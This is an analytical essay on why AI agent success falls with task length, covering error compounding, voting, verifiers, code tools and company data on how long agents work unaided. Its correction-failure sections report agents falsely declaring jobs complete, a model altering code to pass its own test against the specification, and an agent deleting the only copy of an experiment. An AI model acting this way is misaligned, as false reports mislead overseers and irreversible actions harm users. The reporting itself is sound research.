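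Runs also differ from one another on the same task. Wang and colleagues distinguish the average hazard of the runs still on course from the hazard of a single run, which depends on what has happened in it so far. They cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, where a call that departed from the usual route made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This comparison holds the model and the task fixed, so the increase isn't just due to hard tasks producing more such calls.

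If one deviation makes further deviations likely, runs will tend to split into those that go smoothly and those that have little chance of succeeding. *The Horizon Gap* describes the evidence this way, as "bimodal outcomes" whose trigger nobody can yet predict. This split can also make the pooled hazard fall over time, even among runs of a single task, because the runs that go wrong early drop out and leave the smooth ones.

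Suppose an agent has worked for four hours on a job and is still on course. If its supervisor knew nothing about the job in advance, those four hours are evidence that the agent can do it, and the supervisor can reasonably lower their estimate of the remaining risk. But a supervisor who already knew that the agent usually completes this kind of job has learned little, and the agent may now be more likely to make an error than it was at the start. In practice, the supervisor also has to find out whether the run is still on course, which is often the hard part.

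A company that will give an agent a wide variety of unfamiliar jobs can use the pooled curve, because it gives the average success rate at each task length, whatever explains the curve's shape. For a job that comes up every week, running the agent on it ten times would be far more informative than the curve, since the agent's true success rate on that job may be close to zero or one.

### Other reasons long tasks might be harder

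Most of these models explain failure by the number of steps or minutes in which something can go wrong. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by someone who has worked at METR, treats that as only one possible explanation. It assumes that developers train AI models on more short tasks than long ones, since short tasks are easier to make and cheaper to run. The post then considers what makes long tasks hard for a model trained this way.

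Long tasks may require more judgment. A one-minute coding task might be a ten-line function with an obvious test, while an eight-hour task involves many design decisions, and a month-long one involves talking to the people who will use the result. Long tasks may also require narrower expertise. Many of METR's long tasks require specialized knowledge of cryptography or machine learning. The post's author doubts that the need for expertise explains METR's results, because models seem to know those fields well, but thinks it may explain much of their trouble with large projects elsewhere.

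Both explanations fit the finding that repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result, because an agent that lacks the judgment or knowledge for a task will tend to fail it every time.

Random failure at individual steps, the explanation behind Ord's original model, would produce more mixed results. The post's author considers random failure "definitely part of the explanation", but warns against assuming that human time is proportional to an agent's steps. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, which a single failure rate per human minute cannot explain. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. METR doesn't know why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

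Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, tried to preserve the step-by-step account by letting each step have its own chance of success, given the steps before it. In the resulting formula, the logarithm of the probability of success depends on a power of the task's length, as in the Weibull model, and on separate terms for the AI model and the task. The formula accounted for why certain AI models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, which METR's curve had left unexplained. A similar pattern between tasks remained. Some tasks evidently have something in common besides their length, as the explanations based on judgment and expertise would predict.

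The fourth hypothesis is that long runs put a model in unfamiliar situations. Developers may have trained it on tasks much shorter than a 16-hour job that generates tens of millions of tokens, and self-conditioning may also have set in by then. Either effect would make the hazard rise within a run, as it did in Zhao's chains. The author suspects that simple versions of this hypothesis conflict with the evidence, just as the declining failure rate contradicts a constant hazard. But that decline comes from comparing different tasks, so it is not evidence against a hazard that rises within each task.

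The author thinks people neglect the last hypothesis, that long tasks demand better management of time and resources. A model can write a simple function without a plan, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it must decide how to divide the remaining time and computing power and when to abandon an approach. Models often misjudge how long their work takes, and they persist with failing methods. Such an agent might make few mistakes on individual steps and still run out of time, so measuring the accuracy of each step would not reveal the problem.

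## Do tools, checking and error correction flatten the decay?

Agents can usually get help from tools and checks, such as running code and tests, retrying after a failure, or having a second model check their output. A forecaster needs to know whether these aids make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, or only raise them by a similar amount at every length. An aid that only raises them this way can improve the average score substantially and still do little for the longest tasks.

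### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose a step fails with probability e, and a check catches and repairs a fraction c of the failures. The error rate that compounds is then

e(1 − c)

and the depth at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by that number. An agent with 99% success per step reaches 69 steps without a check. It reaches 138 if a check repairs half of its mistakes, 693 if the check repairs 90%, and 6,931 if it repairs 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the depth by as much as going from no check to 90%.

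A check can also introduce errors by "repairing" steps that were already correct. If it breaks a fraction f of the correct steps this way, the error rate becomes e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With f at 0.5%, the check that catches 90% of mistakes extends the depth from 69 steps to 116, rather than the 693 it would reach with f at zero, because correct steps outnumber mistakes by 99 to 1.

The formula assumes that an agent repairs errors immediately, but agents often build on an error for a while before a test fails. Miranda suggests comparing the constant-hazard model with a two-state chain, in which an agent that goes off track has some chance of getting back on. If an agent goes off track with probability e per step and returns with probability r, the share of runs on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that share is 91% after either 100 or 10,000 steps.

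If one error in ten cannot be undone, only about 37% of runs are on track at step 1,000, and that share halves roughly every 760 steps afterward. Over a long enough task, the rate of decay depends almost entirely on the errors that cannot be undone, however well the agent handles the rest.

The slope also depends on how often the work is checked. The table is for an agent with 99% success per step and a judge that never makes a mistake. In one column, the agent does the whole task five times and the judge picks a successful run if there is one. In the last column, the judge checks every step and allows one retry.

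| Steps in the task | One attempt | Best of five whole runs | One retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3% | 95% |

Running a whole task five times makes at least one success at most five times as likely as in a single run, so it raises the curve without changing how steeply it falls on long tasks. Retrying individual steps changes the error rate per step and takes far less compute than five whole runs.

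### Voting, and the errors that attempts share

Few real tasks come with a perfect judge. Voting replaces the judge with repeated attempts at the same step. If three independent attempts each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.03%

This moves the 50% depth from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the cost. The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple model of what happens when they are not. With probability ρ, something common to all the attempts makes them succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. Applied to the same agent, that model gives these depths at 50% success:

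| Chance that attempts share one outcome (ρ) | Three votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,326 steps | no limit |
| 10% | 546 | 693 |
| 30% | 216 | 231 |
| 50% | 134 | 138 |

At 30%, the gain from three votes falls from a factor of 34 to a factor of 3, and adding more votes hardly helps.

Measured correlations tend to be higher than that. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from the same model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, converts correlation into an effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), for N attempts with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At 0.53, the effective number stays below two no matter how many attempts are made. The study tested prompting the model to use a different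 strategy on each attempt as a remedy, but it did not work.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models can outvote the best one even when their errors are unrelated. But that much agreement on wrong answers would defeat most voting schemes. The right answer can win with well under half the votes when the wrong votes are spread across several options.

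The same budget could instead go to one longer attempt. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the two options using an invented curve, on which a single short attempt fails 16% of the time and an attempt with unlimited thinking still fails 8% of the time. Voting over unlimited short attempts would leave a failure rate of ρ times 16%, so it does better only if the correlation ρ is below about a half. Choosing between more attempts and a longer one therefore requires measuring ρ.

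### A million steps without an error

Voting has had one striking success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

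Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for every move. Each call supplies the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which together count as one step and go into the next call. Because no call contains the earlier history, the text stays short, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

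For each move, the system keeps sampling answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. Suppose a right answer has probability p, above one half, and competes with a single wrong answer. The right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a flawless run is the probability of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. At one error per 1,000 moves, a run with one call per move would contain about 1,050 errors. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of no errors, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

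Before counting votes, the system also discards as suspect any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to fix it. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The larger benefit was that fewer moves had wrong answers in both of their first two votes, which is the pattern that shared errors produce.

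With these rules, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed the million moves without a mistake. The researchers had chosen it because error rates on a random sample of moves suggested it was the cheapest way to reach 95% reliability on the whole task with a commercial model. They had therefore used single-step error rates to forecast success on a task far longer than the model could manage alone. The run succeeded as forecast, but a single success is also compatible with a true success rate well below 95%.

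The total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, s. It rises as s ln s, because the lead in votes required for a given overall reliability rises with the logarithm of s. At one error per 1,000 moves, going from 10 disks to 20 multiplies the moves by about 1,000 but raises the required lead only from two votes to three. Giving each call a longer block of moves would be much more expensive, because two attempts have to agree on the entire block. At 99% success per move, blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single moves.

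The errors were not fully independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times, but each run had so few errors that this rules out only heavy overlap. During the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers, the model had read a stack of disks upside down, taken disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto the stack. If that misreading had been more common than the correct reading, more votes would have made the error more likely. Pushkin and Abbé found this problem on a few moves in Checkers Jumping.

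The main objection is that the experiment left out most of what makes long work difficult. The prompt contained the full strategy, the positions of the disks gave all the information the model needed about earlier moves, and a program could check each move against a single right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They also tested a version on multiplication that worked out its own subtasks. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is a step towards working without a supplied plan, but multiplication also divides neatly into parts.

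The experiment shows that a system can complete tasks of almost any length if the steps are small, checkable and more often right than wrong. Meyerson and colleagues say the central open question is how much real work can be divided into such steps.

### What running code changes

The clearest evidence that a tool can flatten a curve comes from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026). Models had to recover a hidden logical formula, made of many small terms, one term at a time. At each step, the model received all the earlier terms, always correct, and 32 new examples. It had to work out what the earlier terms contributed to each example, cancel that out, and identify the next term from what remained. With more earlier terms, the calculation gets longer but the method stays the same. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

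| Model | Earlier terms | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models fell almost to chance without code, but the curve was nearly flat with it. Four more requests to GPT-5.6 Sol ended in server errors, and counting them as failures would put its last result at 88%. At 15 terms, code made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so a test with only short problems would have shown no benefit from code.

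Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the code or just from writing and revising it. They let two small Qwen3 thinking models solve a step with code, left the working program in the conversation, and then turned execution off for the next step. Accuracy dropped to under 1%, and three rounds of revision did not improve it. Without execution, the models had no new information to revise with. Small models without extended reasoning did better with code but still got worse with depth.

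The flat curve in this experiment shows that code can keep the steps from getting harder as a calculation gets longer. It doesn't measure success over a whole task, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier terms at every step, so mistakes couldn't compound. An agent that was right 98% of the time at each of 255 steps, with independent errors, would recover the full formula less than 1% of the time. In practice it would probably do better, since a program that works for one term should work for the next.

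Code can also help by reducing the number of steps, which lowers n in pⁿ without changing p. *E-Bench* (2026) gave models the same product tasks with and without a code tool. On tasks where a model always chose to write code, it made far fewer separate tool calls, and its accuracy often rose. On tasks where it wrote none, its results were nearly the same in both settings. One block of code replaced a long sequence of calls, each of which could have gone wrong.

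There may still be a limit to how much tools help. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) compared four ways for agents to carry out procedures on a telecoms network, and found that packaging a procedure inside a tool made execution faster and more often correct than having the agent reason through each stage. But in its stress test, every model's performance eventually degraded as the number of consecutive tool calls increased. Packaging delays this degradation in tasks that somebody has already turned into procedures.

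### Checks, verifiers and second attempts

In ordinary work, the environment is often the most useful check on an agent's mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which annotators had marked the first mistake. Overall, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software repair and 19% in computer use, which here means command-line tasks.

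Computer-use agents were better than software agents at noticing their mistakes. The software agents' own reasoning missed the error 76% of the time, but a failing test or an error message often revealed it, and a passing test confirmed the repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. If the two recovery rates applied to every error, they would multiply an agent's depth by 3.6 in software and 1.2 in computer use. The real difference is less certain, because the tasks differ in other ways and Rahman and colleagues call their comparison between domains directional.

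Errors cluster in the same records. In software work, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. An agent therefore needs the most help just after a wrong step, although the first mistake doesn't account for the whole difference. Hard tasks and weak models also contribute, since they produce more errors after both correct and wrong steps.

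Writing a check as a program seems to help more than describing it in words. In *Rules to Tools* (2026), agents solving fluid-flow problems completed 21 of 28 runs when they had executable checks and 16 of 28 when they had the same kind of guidance as text. The experiment was small, and agents with executable checks did better on five tasks, worse on one and the same on another. Some of the gains did not depend on the checks catching errors. On two of the tasks that improved, the checks had found nothing wrong with the initial program, and on a third problem the agent repaired code that the checks did not cover.

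When no program can check an agent's work, a second model might be able to. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best scores for locating it exactly were 26.8% on software runs, 32.3% on computer-use runs, and 63.2% on science runs, which were much shorter. This suggests that verifiers also become less reliable as runs get longer, although the kind of work differed too. If c does fall with length, checking will help least on the longest tasks, where it is most needed.

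Judges also made opposite kinds of error when they only had to decide whether a software run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the faulty runs.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier called Scout on the annotated runs and used it to choose among an agent's finished attempts. This raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Choosing with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, gave 80.9% on Terminal-Bench, slightly worse than a single attempt. These are average gains from choosing among whole runs, a method that cannot flatten the curve on very long tasks.

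Retrying whole runs also helps less when failures aren't independent, and the newest evidence suggests they often aren't. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 chains of 5 to 15 software jobs, with four attempts at each chain. A step here is a whole job with a budget of two to four hours, such as moving a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language. Each job starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the full chain in 18.5% of its attempts. If attempts were independent, four at that rate would complete 56% of the chains at least once, but the actual figure was 31.9%. The gap was wider for Claude Fable 5.1, with 54% expected and 24.6% observed.

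Other systems go back to an earlier point in the run instead of starting again. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save matching checkpoints of the agent's context and environment, so the agent can return to one and resume with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised the success rate and the share of requirements met on long engineering assignments. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar method that raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. Rewinding should flatten the curve more than restarting does, because the agent keeps its good early work. An average gain can't confirm this, because it could come from short tasks or long ones.

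Asking an agent to reconsider its answer without new information helps much less. *The Horizon Gap* cites a comparison of three older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model corrected only 16.7%, probably because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to correct. If c equaled those rates, an agent's depth would increase by 37% and 20%, respectively. The survey counts about 1.4 times as many papers on coordinating agents as on recovery, although it describes recovery as the harder unsolved problem.

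### When correction fails

The agents in Zeng and colleagues' experiment could run code and write tests throughout, but their success rate still fell along the chain. Averaged over all nine models, the share of attempts that had passed every job so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of the chain to 9.0% in the last. The pass rate for individual jobs, regardless of earlier results, fell more slowly, from 40.7% to 27.8%. Agents passed 70.2% of jobs that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap must come from inherited bugs, especially since most of the grading tests recheck earlier features. Some comes from mixing strong models with weak ones and easy chains with hard ones. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these causes by starting each job from correct code.

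Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed jobs ran close to the time limit. In 52% of failed jobs, the agent reported that the job was complete and mentioned no problem. These clean reports are weak evidence of success, because jobs with one still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all jobs. Claude Opus 5.5's clean reports were more informative, with 26% of them wrong against its overall failure rate of 43%. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) also found a large gap, for every agent it tested, between the success agents reported and the success people could verify.

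A common reason is that the agent wrote its own tests. If it has misunderstood the specification, its tests contain the same misunderstanding and pass. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, contradicting the standard in its workspace. This is the shared-error problem again, with ρ close to 1. In successful runs of the same jobs, agents more often checked their work against something independent. In one run of a network-security task, Claude Opus 5.5 built an outside conformance suite from a local package registry and fixed the bugs it revealed.

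Finding an error also doesn't help if the agent doesn't act on it. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 68 contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or bad data that caused it. Typically the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that had made the old one fail. These numbers understate how often correction works, because a sample of failed runs leaves out the runs that recovered.

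Plans are particularly hard to repair. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have gone wrong in the same way. Rewinding can help with such errors only if the agent keeps a correct account of why the first attempt failed. Checks on single steps won't catch these errors, because an agent can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly.

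Other mistakes can't be undone even after the agent has understood them. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none of which the task required, and judged 75% of them irreversible. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as a success. A verifier that reads finished runs could reject this one but couldn't recover the data, so checks on irreversible actions have to come before the action. Restoring a checkpoint afterwards can add to the damage. Wang and colleagues note that in current systems a restored agent may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

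## How long do agents work unaided on real jobs?

In ordinary work, the person who gave an agent its job is often the last person to check its work, and can look at its progress, clear up a misunderstanding or take over. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their own staff do this. The figures come from jobs that somebody needed done, so they are more realistic than benchmark results, but they are harder to interpret because nobody controlled which jobs the agents got.

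### OpenAI's research tasks

For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and recorded whether anyone had intervened. "Researchers" here means all members of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

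The analysis covers only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine. Leaving out the uncertain ones can bias a success rate in either direction. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the interventions because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

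On November 18 OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which gives success rates without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so these rates aren't directly comparable with September's. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The other rows are calculated from a curve drawn through those two estimates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

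| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed unaided, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Completed unaided, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, if the hazard were constant | 5% | 21% |
| 50% horizon, logistic curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 50% horizon, Weibull curve | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| 80% horizon, logistic curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
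| 80% horizon, Weibull curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Success falls much more slowly between the two bands than a constant hazard predicts. The Weibull shape parameter, k, is about 0.45 in both months, lower than the 0.6 that Ord found persuasive. As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern. Between August 1 and October 18, according to EconoTimes, agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Errors in the estimated human times also flatten the curve, as they do in METR's data.

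The October 50% horizon, a little over two hours, is the best supported of the calculated figures because it lies close to the data. It is far below the horizons on METR's chart, but the 50% horizon grew at a similar rate. It rose by a factor of 2.6 or 3.8 in seven months, depending on the curve, while METR's doubling time of 131 days implies a factor of 3.1. The 80% horizons require a long extrapolation, and they rise by less than a third on one curve but triple on the other.

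The same curves predict that agents would succeed unaided 14% to 17% of the time on a job of three working days, the length OpenAI had in mind for its intern.

Agents at OpenAI nevertheless run for many hours in total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. A researcher who supervises four agents can tolerate a high failure rate if failures are easy to spot. That may be why the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Even so, people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

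### Google's code changes

Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own work in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development has not sped up significantly from end to end, and that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. According to the underlying figures, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

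The other 12% measures unaided work, but not its length. A code change can be one line or a new subsystem, and agents probably do best at the small ones. The 88% includes changes in which a person and an agent worked together as planned, so it is not a failure rate.

Real work can be hard to score as a success or a failure, as one long run shows. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how the model worked alone for 11 hours to find and fix whatever slowed down Google's open-source toolkit for building agents, which has nearly 17,000 unit tests. Google shipped two of the optimizations and rejected four in review. The two it shipped cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster from a cold start.

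The agent worked unaided for 11 hours and produced something useful, but a team that merged all of the agent's changes without review would have shipped four that Google's engineers didn't want. The post was part of the model's launch, and a single run chosen for publication can't provide a success rate.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to test real work under more controlled conditions. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

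These percentages measure the quality of the work, not how often it was good enough. If passing meant meeting an employee's standard, all six models would score zero. On one task, analyzing a data center, only two models, both Claude, met the lower standard of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR's November results on work that requires judgment are consistent with this.

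Epoch also found that the models ranked their own output above better work by people. OpenAI's success rates may therefore be too high, because they depend on an AI classifier. If the classifier has a similar bias toward the work of the agents it grades, it will pass some work that a person would reject. Epoch's hand grading avoids this problem but is too slow for the thousands of tasks that a company delegates.

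### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are "badly misleading". Naam found that benchmarks imply agents can complete, with 80% success, tasks tens of times longer than those they complete at that rate inside the two companies.

Each of Naam's ratios divides a benchmark horizon by an internal one. The benchmark horizons came from the conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores mentioned earlier, not from METR measurements. That conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure falls between the 10 and 16 minutes that the two curves in the table above give for October.

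Naam also calculated ratios that match the models on both sides, and these are much smaller, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The larger ratios compare the benchmark frontier with whatever models the companies' staff were using, and this mismatch accounts for roughly three quarters of their size. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

The gap between the two horizons widens as the required success rate rises, because success falls more gradually with task length on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. At 50% success, the converted horizon of around 130 hours is about 60 times the roughly two hours that OpenAI's figures imply, and at 80% the ratio is more than twice as large.

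Naam doesn't blame the people who made the benchmarks and forecasts, since they had no data from real work. Benchmarks need tasks with a clear pass or fail, which favors tidy problems. METR (2025) had warned in August of that year that scores on such tasks might overstate how useful models are on real jobs.

Naam's second claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would predict. This claim is less secure because growth in an 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table shows that from March to October, the 80% horizon rose slightly under one curve and tripled under the other. At 50% success, where the two curves nearly agree about October, growth over those seven months was close to METR's trend.

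### Three objections

Naam answers three objections in an addendum. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Epoch's own test supports this objection, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index but differed by 17 points on its staff's work. Converting the index to hours also requires extrapolating beyond the range METR could measure well, which ended at 16 hours until late November, so the index could rank models correctly and still predict hours poorly.

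The index conversion may exaggerate the gap, but some gap would remain without it. In February, METR measured an 80% horizon of more than an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. That is at least five times the 12 minutes Naam infers for OpenAI's agents months later, even though those agents used newer models.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a lower bar than finishing it unaided. The figure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained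 most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting.

That estimate can't settle the dispute, because it comes from clearly defined tasks, and Naam's complaint is that progress on such tasks doesn't carry over to real work. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) uses OpenAI's figures to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a large effect should also be visible at OpenAI. Lines of code per contributor there had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments also need computing power, however, so their number could level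 off even if agents were getting much better at running them.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so Anthropic would have to be almost two years ahead at 131 days per doubling, and 15 months ahead even at 89 days.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, no agent can exceed 80% success, and there is no 80% horizon at any length.

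If 10% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands are impossible, then agents completed 51% and 39% of the possible ones in October, and the logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% are impossible, the horizon rises to 44 minutes. Even this large correction accounts for a factor of less than three.

Familiarity with the work could explain another part of the gap. METR times contractors who have never seen the code, while a researcher who estimates that a job will take an hour is probably thinking of a colleague who knows the project. If a newcomer needs three times as long, and a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the model-matched ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to about 4. Nobody has measured either quantity at OpenAI, so this calculation only illustrates how much of the ratio could come from differences in definition.

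The remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work. METR gives its agents complete written instructions. On an ordinary job, a researcher who can answer questions later has less reason to write everything down, so the agent has to guess or wait. Failures caused by vague requests still count for someone who wants to leave an agent alone with the kind of requests people actually make.

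### What people choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Evidence from its customers suggests that such changes are large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that over 70% of users had asked for a task of more than one hour by May, and describes users moving to longer and harder tasks as Codex improved.

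These figures describe the tasks people requested, not what the agent completed. A model estimated how long the tasks would take a human, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) points out, and the data came from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. Even so, a tenfold rise is too large to be explained by noise in the estimates.

If researchers give an agent harder tasks as it improves, its overall success rate can hide the progress. Suppose in March an agent completes 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 5% of hard ones, and researchers give it nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 54.5%. By October it completes 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but researchers now give it equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 55%.

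Changes in the mix of tasks researchers delegate can also make agents appear to improve. OpenAI reported success rates of 25% for inference code and 79% for monitoring training runs. If researchers had at first delegated only inference code, then made monitoring 39% of the tasks they delegated, average success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers delegate many other kinds of work, so this probably isn't what happened. But a shift in the mix could produce a rise as large as the one OpenAI found, and dividing tasks by length doesn't prevent this.

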